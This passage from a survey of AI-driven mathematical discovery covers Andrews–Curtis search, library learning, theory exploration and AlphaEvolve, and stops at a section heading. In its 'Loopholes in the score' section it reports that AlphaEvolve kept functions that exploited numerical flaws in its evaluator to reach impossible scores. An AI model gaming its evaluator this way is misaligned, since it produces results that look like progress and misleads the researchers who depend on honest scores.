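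Greedy search also shortened AK(5), whose relators have 17 letters in total. After visiting 20 million presentations, it found an equivalent one with 16. The team studied the moves and found that for every n, AK(n) is equivalent to a presentation with n + 11 letters. AK(n) itself has 2n + 7, so the new presentation is shorter from n = 5 onwards.

A third case began with *Towards computer-assisted proofs of parametric Andrews-Curtis simplifications, II*, in which Lisitsa (2024) used an automated theorem prover to solve the presentations with n = 3 to 8 in one branch of the Miller–Schupp family. Lisitsa then studied the solutions by hand and conjectured a general pattern. Shehper and colleagues later solved the whole branch by swapping the names of x and y, which turns every presentation in it into one with n = 1, which they had already solved. In all these cases, the computer found individual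 solutions and people found the argument that covers infinitely many.

### Two humps

Greedy search with substitutions solved 604 of the 1,190 test presentations after visiting at most 10,000 presentations. Raising the limit to a million added only 36, and raising it to ten million added none, which left 550 unsolved. Fagan and colleagues call this a *two-hump distribution*: most presentations are either easy or too hard for the search, with very few in between.

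The second hump could contain presentations with no solution, presentations with extremely long ones, or both. Fagan and colleagues found that many of its 550 presentations are equivalent to one another and sorted them into 261 classes, so solving one member of a class would solve the rest. However, Carreras (2026) points out in *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier* that the team published neither its classification method nor the moves connecting the presentations.

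Shehper and colleagues stated that four unsolved presentations with 14 letters are equivalent to AK(3), but did not give the moves. Carreras, an independent researcher who worked with AI systems, published lists of 66 and 13 moves for two of them, which a small program can check in under a second. For the other two, an exhaustive search showed that any path to AK(3) by substitutions must pass through a presentation with at least 27 letters, almost twice as many as at the start. A search that prefers short presentations will have great difficulty finding such a path, if one exists. A path that uses other moves might avoid presentations this long.

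To see whether the two humps were peculiar to the Miller–Schupp family, Fagan and colleagues listed 213,946 presentations of the trivial group with at most 19 letters, and found the two humps there too. Greedy search solved 125,192 of them, half after visiting no more than about 51 presentations. It failed to solve the rest even after visiting ten million presentations for each.

### A game to create harder problems

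The gap in the middle is a serious obstacle for a learning program, which needs problems that are hard but solvable. AlphaProof got them by generating variations of its target problem.

For a Rubik's cube, one can create practice problems by scrambling a solved cube. Scrambling the relators x and y with random moves doesn't work nearly as well, because greedy search easily shortens the result again. Scrambling AK(3) doesn't help either, since the search leads back to AK(3).

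Fagan and colleagues instead started from solved presentations and replaced the generators throughout. For example, we can replace every x in both relators with xy, and undo this by replacing every x with xy⁻¹. Making the same replacement in each step of a known solution gives a sequence of moves that turns the new presentation's relators into xy and y. A few more moves, like those in the first example above, turn these into x and y. The new presentation is therefore solvable, but its short solutions often pass through much longer presentations, and a program that isn't given the replacement will have difficulty finding them.

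The team then set up a game between two programs. A *generator* chooses a series of such replacements, and a *solver*, in this case greedy search, tries to solve the resulting presentation by visiting at most 10,000 presentations. The generator gets a higher reward if the solver fails, visits many presentations or passes through long ones. It learned to produce harder problems than those made by random replacements. The team used it to build a collection of about 1.1 million presentations, each with at most 30 letters and a guaranteed solution.

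These problems helped the learning program only a little. The best earlier version, which used elementary moves, had solved 457 of the 1,190 test presentations. The new version, which used substitutions and a neural network designed for rings of letters, solved 588 on average. Further training raised this to 605 with problems from the game and to 607 with the 125,192 solved presentations from the systematic list, so the game was no more useful than plain enumeration in this test.

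The best single run solved 610 presentations, 30 fewer than greedy search. The program had trained on the 640 presentations that greedy search solved, so its scores don't measure how well it would do on unfamiliar ones. It never solved any of the other 550, even when the team included them in its training.

Learning did lead to shorter solutions. Among the hard problems where both methods needed at least 50 substitutions, greedy search found the shorter solution only twice. Fagan and colleagues conclude that further progress will require learning, not marginal improvements to classical search. Ten times more searching solved no new problems, which supports their claim about classical search. But the learning program solved no new problems either, so their results don't yet support the claim that progress will require learning.

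### Lemmas from a language model

Language models can also find new moves in old solutions. *AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery for the Andrews–Curtis Conjecture* (2025) describes a program that checks solutions and converts them into Lean proofs. Language models then looked for patterns in these proofs and stated them as general theorems. The team built the theorems into the training of a reinforcement-learning program, which solved more presentations and learned more efficiently than it did without them.

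Unlike a copied sequence of moves, a theorem can contain variables, so it can describe a family of moves. Of the Andrews–Curtis experiments, this one comes closest to having a machine propose such a family. The models may have already learned about substitution from their training data, so it is harder to tell whether they discovered anything.

Together, the runs solved 753 members of the Miller–Schupp family. That family is infinite, so the total isn't directly comparable with the 640 out of 1,190 that greedy search solved. Gukov worked on both projects, and in November 2026 his group's website, CaltechMathAI, still listed 550 unsolved examples.

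General-purpose theorem provers can also search for solutions without learned guidance. *Probabilistic Automaton Classifier Applied to Examples Related to the Andrews-Curtis Conjecture* (Fairbank, Lisitsa and Vernitski, 2026) describes an approach in which the statement R(r, s) means that the moves can reach the relators r and s. Each kind of move becomes a rule, such as "from R(r, s), infer R(rs, s)". The conjugation rule has a variable that stands for any word, so the prover can reason about a whole family of conjugations at once. Such provers have found one solution with more than 8,000 moves and another that took about 74 days of computing.

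Fairbank and colleagues tried to guide the search with a learned classifier. They trained it to distinguish presentations near the start from presentations near the goal, then continued the search from the ones it misclassified, hoping that these lay between the two. This sometimes helped, but in other cases the prover did well by itself, and they call the benefit of combining the methods inconclusive.

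### AK(3) at the end of 2026

The Andrews–Curtis conjecture and AK(3) are still open. *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis counterexamples* (Fagan and McCammond, 2026), dated 25 November, describes the conjecture as "wide open, likely to be false". Earlier searches had solved every presentation of the trivial group with two generators and at most 12 letters in its relators, and shown that every one with 13 letters is either solvable or equivalent to AK(3). AK(3) is therefore the shortest potential counterexample with two generators.

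Some progress has come without search. Lackenby (2026), in *The stable Andrews-Curtis conjecture and thickenable presentations of the trivial group*, proves the conjecture for *thickenable* presentations, those whose associated two-dimensional shape fits inside a suitable kind of three-dimensional space. The proof covers all such presentations, however many moves their solutions need.

A weaker version, the *stable* conjecture, also lets us add a new generator z together with the relator z at any point, and later remove such a pair. We can then multiply the relator z by suitable conjugates of the other relators to turn it into the equation z = w for any word w, so z can serve as an abbreviation for w, much like Cook's new variables in the pigeonhole proof. Even with these extra moves, nobody has solved AK(3).

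Fagan and McCammond study the stable version by translating presentations into *fake surfaces*. These are shapes made of sheets that can meet three at a time along lines, and the lines can cross at points. Computations have settled every relevant fake surface with up to six crossing points. AK(3) has one with seven, which makes it the smallest open case by this measure too.

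## Machines that build their own lemmas, concepts and moves

In the Andrews–Curtis experiments, the most useful family of moves came from a 1993 paper, and people adapted it for the search. To propose such a family on its own, a program would have to generate candidates, decide which to keep before it has used them much, and discard those that slow it down.

Generating candidates is easy, but most are worthless. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of taking some true statements, joining every pair with "and", then doing the same with the results. After four rounds, ten statements become 10¹⁶ true statements that aren't worth knowing.

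Even useful candidates add to the branching factor. A program that keeps everything it learns can therefore end up slower than it was at the start, which the AI researcher Steven Minton called the *utility problem* in the 1980s.

Researchers have tried several ways around these difficulties. They can be compared by asking whether the candidates were new families with parameters or only frequent sequences, whether the candidates helped on problems outside the training set, and whether a mathematician would recognise them.

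### Theory exploration

*Theory exploration* programs take a set of definitions and look for facts about them, usually with no particular theorem in mind. Einarsdóttir (2025), in *Theory Exploration*, describes one called QuickSpec, which finds equations between functions in the programming language Haskell. Given addition and 0, it would work roughly like this:

1. Build every expression up to a size limit, such as x, x + 0, 0 + x, x + y and y + x.
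2. Evaluate the expressions on many random inputs. For x = 3 and y = 5, the first three give 3 and the last two give 8. (One input is not enough, since x + y and x × y agree when both numbers are 2.)
3. Conjecture that expressions are equal if they agreed every time.
4. Drop any equation that follows from earlier ones. Here 0 + x = x follows from x + 0 = x and x + y = y + x.

The tests make an equation plausible but don't prove it. Another program, Hipster, passes QuickSpec's equations to the proof assistant Isabelle and discards those whose proofs are too easy. The user decides what counts as easy, which might include proofs that only rewrite with known equations but not proofs by induction. This is a sensible way to score a lemma before anyone has used it, because a fact that the prover can quickly rederive saves little work.

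QuickSpec can search only fairly small expressions because there are so many longer ones. Einarsdóttir's program RoughSpec searches only for facts of certain shapes, or *templates*, such as F(x, y) = F(y, x). For addition and multiplication, it found twelve laws in less than half a second, including the associative and distributive laws. People wrote RoughSpec's templates. In a later program, Lemmanaid, a language model trained on experts' lemmas generates the template and a conventional program fills it in. The combination worked better than either part alone.

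Each equation holds for all values of its variables, so it gives a family of rewriting moves. The equations also help with theorems that the program was not looking for. Einarsdóttir and her co-workers added QuickSpec's lemmas to the prover Vampire and tuned its search settings. With both changes, Vampire found more proofs on standard sets of induction problems than any earlier method. Mathematicians would recognise many of the lemmas, since one of Einarsdóttir's main tests is whether a program rediscovers lemmas that experts chose to write down.

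The same kind of enumeration could help prove a single theorem. In *Top-down Automated Theorem Proving*, Larson and Van Cleemput (2023) propose that a program look for properties that lie between the assumption and the conclusion. Their example is Dirac's theorem, which says that a graph with n vertices has a cycle through all of them if each vertex has at least n/2 neighbours. One intermediate property is that the vertices of any longest path also lie on a cycle. The longest path is an auxiliary object, which the program could use only if it already had that concept or could build it from others.

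### Learning by compression

*Library learning* starts from solved problems instead of definitions and looks for parts that the solutions share. It tries to make the following total as small as possible:

size of the library + size of all solutions written with the library

This example uses three toy proofs in the style of the Andrews–Curtis solutions. The move rotate(k) shifts the first k letters of a word to its end, and rotate(−k) undoes this.

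- Proof 1: rotate(2), multiply, rotate(−2), invert, rotate(5), multiply, rotate(−5)
- Proof 2: rotate(3), multiply, rotate(−3), invert, rotate(2), multiply, rotate(−2)
- Proof 3: rotate(4), multiply, rotate(−4), invert, rotate(7), multiply, rotate(−7)

To compare possible additions to the library, we count every move name and every number as one unit, so each proof has size 11.

| New library entry | Its size | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Total |
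|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| All of proof 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 34 |
| rotate(2), multiply, rotate(−2) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 30 |
| rotate(k), multiply, rotate(−k), for any k | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Memorising a whole proof makes the total larger, and storing the one fixed sequence that occurs twice saves only a little. The family with parameter k saves the most, because all three proofs use the same pattern with different numbers. Compression can therefore find families that a program that only copied frequent sequences would miss.

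With a suitable definition of size, the total also accounts for the utility problem. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) measures a solution's size by how unlikely the program would be to produce it by picking items from the library at random. If all b items are equally likely, a solution with d choices has size d log b, the logarithm of bᵈ, so a new entry has to shorten enough solutions to make up for the larger b. But this calculation covers only solved problems, and the next ones may not need the new entry.

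DreamCoder writes programs from examples of their input and output. It repeats three phases. First, it searches for programs that solve its training tasks. Then it rewrites the solutions in many equivalent ways and adds shared parts to its library. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which library functions a task needs, using solved tasks and random programs built from the library. A growing library gives the search more functions to try, but the network rules out most of them at each step.

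The rewriting matters because a shared part may become visible only after the solutions are rearranged. From one program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted 1 from each, DreamCoder extracted *map*, a standard programming function that applies any given operation to every element of a list. To find it, DreamCoder had to consider about 10¹⁴ rewritten versions, which it stored in a compact form. Because map takes a whole operation as its parameter, it covers a much broader family than the one in the toy example.

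The library also helped on new problems. Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing tasks from a competition after training it on other tasks. With ten minutes per task, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another experiment, DreamCoder learned to sort lists with five calls to library functions. The same program takes 32 calls when written in the original functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

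*Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (Xin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applied compression to 918 human-written proofs in the proof assistant Rocq. Its program, TacMiner, turns each proof into a graph, with arrows from each tactic to the later tactics that use its results. This lets it find a repeated pattern even when unrelated steps separate the pattern's parts. One pattern it found was "simplify a hypothesis, then rewrite with it", which works for any suitable hypothesis and would be familiar to most Rocq users. When TacMiner learned from 65% of the proofs, its new tactics shortened the remaining proofs by 26%.

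The new tactics also helped Copra, a prover that uses a language model, prove 30 of 50 theorems instead of 11. The gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample, because the team chose theorems that Copra could partly prove and whose known proofs could use at least one of the new tactics.

TacMiner cannot learn a tactic that chooses its steps by inspecting the goal, because its graphs record only the steps taken, not the reasons for them. In the toy example, compression likewise finds the pattern "rotate by k, multiply, rotate back", but not the rule that k should bring the matching letters to the end of the word. Substitution is useful in the Andrews–Curtis problem mostly because of that rule, and without it the search still has to find k by trial and error.

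### Problems just within reach

DreamCoder and TacMiner need people to supply tasks or proofs. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, which starts with only the axioms of a subject and an untrained language model. In each round, the model writes 200 conjectures, constrained to be grammatical, and tries to prove them with Monte Carlo tree search.

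Minimo measures the difficulty of each proof by how unlikely its steps were under the current policy. It labels the hardest 10% of the proved statements "hard" and the easiest half "trivial", trains the model to write statements with a given label, and then asks it for hard ones. As the prover improves, statements that used to be hard become easy, so the conjectures have to become harder.

At first, Minimo proves only 10–20% of its conjectures. It learns from failed attempts by finding other statements that it proved along the way. For example, a failed attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may contain a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which becomes a training example. Without these extra examples, Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

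Poesia and colleagues tested the system on 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, an introduction to Lean. Its success rate on both sets rose during training, although it had not trained on either. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

Minimo therefore improved on outside problems without gaining any new moves. It never adds a theorem to its library, so it starts every proof from the axioms. It often makes its conjectures harder just by making them longer. In group theory, with e as the identity element, the conjecture with the longest proof is that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), which mathematicians would consider too trivial to state. Poesia and colleagues see the fixed library as a major limitation. But a growing library would bring back the utility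 problem, because their program becomes very slow when it has to list every way to apply a large library.

### A measure of interest

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes Fermat, a program that proposes definitions as well as statements. Nine of its rules make new concepts from old ones. One rule turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. Another can count the divisors of a number, and a third can fix this count at two, which gives the primes. Four more rules turn concepts into conjectures, which an automated prover tries to settle.

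Fermat uses a measure of interest, a short program that scores each concept, to choose which concepts to develop. People wrote these measures for earlier systems, including one that favours concepts that take few steps to construct. For Fermat, a language model writes many measures, and the system tries each in explorations of up to a minute. A measure does well if the exploration rediscovers many of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook. The language model then writes variants of the best measures.

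Starting from basic arithmetic, the search rediscovered an average of 4.4 of the 180 items with random choices, 8.6 with the best hand-written measure, and 24.0 with the best evolved measures, though this last result varied widely between runs. The method also builds a library of useful subroutines from good measures, but this made little difference, as the average without it was 22.4.

Mathematicians would recognise the 24 items because the textbook contains them. But the same 180 items were used both to select the measures and to calculate the final score. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn to steer towards known concepts, but not that it could spot a valuable concept that people haven't named yet. The concepts have variables, so they can describe families, but people wrote the rules for building these concepts. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that how a program could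 invent such rules is an open problem.

Fermat also ran into the utility problem. By the time it discovered the primes, it had collected so many other concepts that it had difficulty doing anything valuable with them. Its measures also overrated equality, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

### Theorems from three axioms

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, built a program that does add theorems to its library, and trained it without any human proofs or problems. It works in propositional logic, where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". There are three axioms:

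1. A → (B → A)
2. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
3. (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Each letter can stand for any formula. The only rule of inference, *modus ponens*, derives Y from X and X → Y. The program keeps a stack of formulas and has four moves. It can put one of the axioms on top of the stack, or apply modus ponens to the top two formulas, automatically substituting formulas for letters so that the rule applies. An attempt has at most seven moves.

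Whenever the stack contains exactly one formula, the program has proved a theorem. It saves the theorem as a goal for later attempts and trains its policy on the moves that led to it, so an attempt can be useful even if it misses its goal.

After about 205,000 attempts, the program chooses theorems for its library. It first removes special cases. For example, (A → B) → (A → B) is a special case of A → A, so only A → A stays. It then ranks the remaining theorems by how reliably it can prove them again. If it has succeeded in m out of n attempts, the score is (m + 1)/(n + 2), and the program prefers the lowest scores. A theorem with no successes in eight attempts scores 0.1 and ranks ahead of one with nine successes in ten, which scores about 0.83. As in Hipster, the idea is that a lemma saves more work if it is hard to prove again.

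Each chosen theorem becomes a new move that puts it on the stack. The program added 20 theorems after the first generation, then 10, 5, 2 and 1, or 38 in all. The original four moves allow only 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of seven moves, so the program could have tried them all in the first generation without any learning. With the 38 added moves, there are 42 moves and about 230 billion sequences. A library theorem can itself depend on earlier ones, so seven moves can now stand for a much longer proof from the axioms.

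Over six generations the program found tens of thousands of theorems, including nine of 30 problems from Kleene's textbook. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved seven of the 30 in the same system. GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, while the program made more than a million attempts in total, so these results don't show that the program is the better prover. The problems are difficult only because the proof system is cumbersome. A truth table, which checks every combination of true and false, would confirm any of them almost immediately.

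A better test of the library is whether it helps a different prover. GPT-5 solved more problems when Ota and colleagues included the 38 theorems in its prompt. One of these problems was A → (¬A → B), which it proved with the help of two library theorems:

- T1: ¬A → (A → B)
- T2: (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

Logicians know T1 as the principle of explosion, which says that anything follows from a contradiction. T2 looks strange, because it is just the second axiom with an extra assumption D that seems to do nothing. But D is useful here. Applying T2 to T1 gives

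D → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)).

The second axiom turns this into (D → (¬A → A)) → (D → (¬A → B)). If we choose A for D, the part before the main arrow becomes A → (¬A → A), which is a case of the first axiom. Modus ponens then gives A → (¬A → B).

Each of the 38 theorems provides a family of moves, since its letters can stand for any formulas. The theorems helped on problems that the program had not trained on. A logician would recognise some of them at once and others only after seeing them in use. This is the clearest case so far of a program finding useful lemmas without learning from human mathematics, although it did so in a very small system.

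Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a program for autonomous discovery should keep finding new things when it runs in a loop and adds its discoveries to its knowledge. Ota and colleagues reduced the number of new entries in their library to zero by the sixth generation, so we can't tell how far it could have grown or whether later additions would have continued to help.

### What language models already know

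Large language models are trained on much of the mathematical literature, so they might already contain all the techniques such programs are trying to find. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, solved open problems with lemmas that a general language model had proposed.

Experiments with programs give this view some support. In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) compared DreamCoder with a language model that had no library. On average, DreamCoder solved 44% of string-editing tasks and the language model solved 76%. Grand and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what the model already knew, such as which letters are vowels. Without that knowledge, a search would have to find the five vowels among 26⁵ (about 12 million) combinations of letters.

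Adding a library created by compression lowered the language model's score to 53%. The new functions had names like "fn_42", which didn't indicate their purpose. When a second language model wrote descriptive names and explanations, the score rose to 63%. The full system, LILO, also searches systematically and solved 77%, about the same as the language model without a library. On drawing tasks, LILO solved 49%, compared with 38% for a language model with the same kind of search but no library, though the results varied a lot between runs.

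The libraries were more clearly useful when Grand and colleagues removed the language model and ran an ordinary search with a fixed time limit. This search solved 22% of the string tasks with the basic functions, 42% with DreamCoder's library and 64% with LILO's, which the language model had helped to build.

Reusing a known family of moves is still different from proposing a new one. To reuse substitution, a model has to see that it fits the problem. Other people have already noticed the pattern, stated it in general form and recorded where it works. To propose a new family, a program has to notice a pattern in its own work, find the right parameters and judge its value with no record of past success. A large stock of techniques helps with this only if the new family resembles an old one. GPT-5 had presumably read plenty of logic, but it still failed to prove A → (¬A → B) in an unfamiliar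 system until it was given suitable lemmas. (GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models may well not need them.)

A new family also has to remain available after the proof in which it first appears. A language model can't reuse a trick it invented in an earlier proof unless its harness saves a description or further training teaches it the trick. Even within one project, the agent Rethlas failed to detect that its own construction could refute a second conjecture. Grand and colleagues point out that solved examples kept in a model's prompt can serve as a sort of library, and their language model without a separate library did improve this way. But the examples don't include the general rule, so the model has to work it out again each time.

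## Searching for constructions scored by a program

Keeping earlier successes in a language model's prompt works particularly well when a program can score each new attempt. Many open problems allow this, because a single graph, matrix or set of points would settle them or improve the best known result. This object is nearly the whole proof, and checking it is often a short calculation. In July 2026, for instance, Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture with one polynomial map. Liu reports that the counterexample was formally verified within a day.

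### The loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-documented system of this kind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with the problem of connecting 50 vertices with as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a cycle of length four. A graph's score could be its number of edges minus a penalty for each forbidden cycle. An ordinary local search starts from a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score improves. It often gets stuck at a mediocre graph that no single change improves.

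AlphaEvolve changes programs that produce graphs, not the graphs themselves:

1. The system keeps a collection of programs and their scores.
2. It shows a language model some of the best programs, and the model writes modified versions.
3. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs each new program and scores the graph it produces.
4. The programs with the highest scores form the basis for the next round.

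This helps because many of the best objects have short descriptions. The best graph in this example, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 edges, and a single rule produces all of them. The rule starts with five pentagons and five pentagrams, with each group numbered from 0 to 4 and the corners of each shape numbered from 0 to 4 in order. Corner j of pentagon h is then joined to corner h·i + j of pentagram i, counting modulo 5. A local search would have to find this graph among 2¹²²⁵ possibilities, most of which have no short description. Asking a language model for a program takes far more computation than changing an edge, but the system may need to try thousands or millions of times fewer candidates.

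AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch used the same loop to write functions of 10 to 20 lines, and found new constructions for the cap-set problem. PatternBoost (2024) alternated local search with a neural network trained on the best objects found so far, and disproved a 30-year-old conjecture.

AlphaEvolve has a *search mode* for problems where the object has no short description, or where the score is so quick to calculate that a local search does better by testing far more candidates. In this mode, the language model writes programs that search for the object. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one request to the language model can lead to millions of tests. The most successful programs tend to make large changes early in a run and fine adjustments later.

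A search program contains its own rules for changing a candidate, so in this mode the language model writes new moves as well as choosing among them. The evaluator's scores immediately show whether the new moves help, but the moves are tailored to one problem, and Georgiev and colleagues found the evolved search programs hard to interpret.

### Sixty-seven problems

A team that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of them already solved. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average. The team also reported its failures, which makes the results more informative than a list of successes. But most of the problems could be stated as improving a number, so the success rate is weak evidence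 of how well AlphaEvolve would do in mathematics generally.

Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Nobody knows whether 593 is the maximum, since the best proven upper limit is 868.

Other improvements were larger. One problem is to find how flat the convolution of a non-negative function with itself can be, on a scale where 1 is perfectly flat. The published record was 0.88922, and a quick run of AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based optimisation. In a later, longer run, AlphaEvolve found that gradient methods worked well, combined them with other techniques, and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps.

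### Difference bases

A *difference basis* for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for 6:

1 = 1 − 0,  2 = 6 − 4,  3 = 4 − 1,  4 = 4 − 0,  5 = 6 − 1,  6 = 6 − 0

The aim is to cover many numbers with few elements, so a set with k elements scores k²/n, and lower is better. The example scores 16/6, or about 2.667. Since k elements have at most k(k − 1)/2 positive differences, every score is above 2.

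As n grows, the best possible score approaches a constant C. No set for any n can score below C, so each set's score is an upper bound on C. The record was a set of 128 elements for n = 6,166, which scores 128²/6,166 ≈ 2.6571.

A literature-search tool built on Google's Gemini suggested this problem to the team. They asked AlphaEvolve to find a number n and a difference basis for it with a better score. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record without expert advice. The team then gave it code that generates *Singer difference sets*, and it reached 2.6390.

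For any prime power q, a Singer set has q + 1 elements, and their differences give every non-zero remainder modulo v = q² + q + 1 exactly once. For q = 2, the set {0, 1, 3} is a Singer set modulo 7. Its differences are 1, 2, 3, −1, −2 and −3, and the negative ones leave the remainders 6, 5 and 4.

To cover whole numbers instead of remainders, we can place copies of the Singer set at 0, v, 4v and 6v, following the basis {0, 1, 4, 6}. Every number up to 6v is a difference between two elements of the Singer set plus a multiple of v from 0 to 6v, and each of these multiples is a difference between two of the four positions. For q = 31, this gives 4 × 32 = 128 elements and covers every number up to at least 6 × 993 = 5,958. The old record set has the same number of elements and covers every number up to a slightly higher limit.

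People supplied the score and the most important ingredient, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to use that ingredient. The result doesn't show that the upper bound of 2.6390 is optimal. A separate argument proves that C is at least 2.434, and no example can raise that lower bound. AlphaEvolve looks for examples, so it usually helps with only one of the two bounds.

### What the hints changed

Another hint, about *Nikodym sets*, contained no mathematical technique. These sets lie in a plane over a finite field, a number system with q elements, so the plane has q² points. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave as many points as possible out of the set.

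When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q. For q = 101² = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million and q log q is about 94,000. When the team repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known size.

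This is unusually clear evidence that knowing a good answer exists can be a form of expert guidance. For an open problem, people may guess the best possible size, but they can't be sure they're right.

In a problem about overlapping triangles, expert hints mattered more for finding a general rule than for solving single cases. The task is to place n thin triangles, each with a different slant, so that together they cover as little area as possible. For particular values of n, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by the mathematician Uri Keich within one or two hours, without expert hints. When it had to write a single readable program that worked for every n, its programs did worse than Keich's construction for large n. Keich's construction requires n to be a power of two, but after the team suggested it as a starting point, AlphaEvolve produced versions that also worked for other values of n.

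Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They did not test this in a controlled trial, and experts may also have written better evaluators.

### Loopholes in the score

The search keeps a high-scoring program even if the score comes from a flaw in the evaluator. In the first problem the team tried, the language model could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

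Checking a condition at only a few points creates a similar loophole. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests only whole numbers. The function (x − ½)² − 0.2 passes because it equals 0.05 at 0 and 1 and is larger at every other whole number, but it equals −0.2 at x = ½. For later problems of this type, the team allowed only functions made of steps of fixed width, which left fewer such loopholes.

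An accurate score can still guide a search poorly. In a problem about cylinders that should all touch one another, the obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but that number doesn't change when two cylinders move closer together without touching. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster.

Writing the evaluator therefore takes expertise. Lean's kernel is an evaluator too, but many people use and examine the same kernel, whereas AlphaEvolve usually needs a new evaluator for each problem.

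### From particular cases to every prime

To find general constructions, the team used a *generalizer mode*, in which one program must build an object for any n and is scored on its average result over many values of n. Showing AlphaEvolve only its best solutions for small n often worked better and seemed to encourage simpler, more general ideas.

The clearest success concerned *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, with coordinates taken modulo a prime p, the aim is to find a Kakeya set with as few points as possible. For every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found one with

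p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space.

Good scores on many primes don't prove that a construction works for every prime. Deep Think, a version of Gemini designed for long reasoning, derived the formula and proved it, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, where a computer can check it. AI systems had also found the construction, after people chose the problem and the score. The mathematical gain was modest, because the first two terms of the formula were already known.

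In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand. The construction turned out to be very close to one in a published paper, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper.

For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated construction. Georgiev and colleagues simplified it by hand and added probabilistic ideas, obtaining a result that beat both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record. Tao developed this new result in a separate paper. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

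### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A *Hadamard matrix* is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The number of rows, called the order, must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. The Hadamard conjecture is that a matrix exists for every multiple of 4. From 2005 the smallest unsettled order was 668, and in February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI added this case to a benchmark of open problems.

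On 12 August, Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle announced Hadamard matrices for order 668 and the eleven other missing orders below 2,000. In a post quoted in *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026), Alpöge called the work "weekend fun" with his two colleagues and Claude. The announcement included the matrices but did not explain how the team found them.

*Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) verified all twelve by matrix multiplication and worked out their structure. Each uses an array that Jean-Marie Goethals and Johan Jacob Seidel published in 1970. In its simplest form, the array builds a matrix of order 4m from four sequences of m signs. The test shifts each sequence cyclically by s places, multiplies it term by term with the original, and adds the products. The four totals must sum to zero for every s from 1 to m − 1.

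For order 12, we can use the sequence + + + once and − + + three times. For either shift, the first sequence gives 3 and each of the others gives −1, so the sum is 3 − 3 = 0. These 12 signs determine all 144 entries of the matrix.

The matrix of order 668 has 446,224 entries. It uses a variant of the array with a border four entries wide and four sequences of 166 signs, whose totals must add up to −4. This leaves 664 signs to choose, or about 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. Some of the other matrices have symmetries that leave fewer signs to choose. For order 1,948, for example, 55 choices determine all 487 signs in each of the four sequences.

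Experts usually choose such a representation. The finished matrices show that the search used a known array, but not whether Claude or its users chose it, or who designed the search. The result is still complete, because a matrix that passes the test proves that its order is possible, and the problem doesn't require finding a better one.

Three of the twelve matrices have wider borders. Egan and colleagues turned the pattern of these three into a general theorem and used it, with search programs written by Claude, to construct matrices of orders 5,788 and 8,476. Together with other people's searches, their work reduced the number of unsettled orders up to 10,000 from 133 to 95. The smallest unsettled order is now 2,396. The conjecture covers infinitely many orders, so finding matrices one at a time cannot prove it.

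### Elliptic curves of high rank

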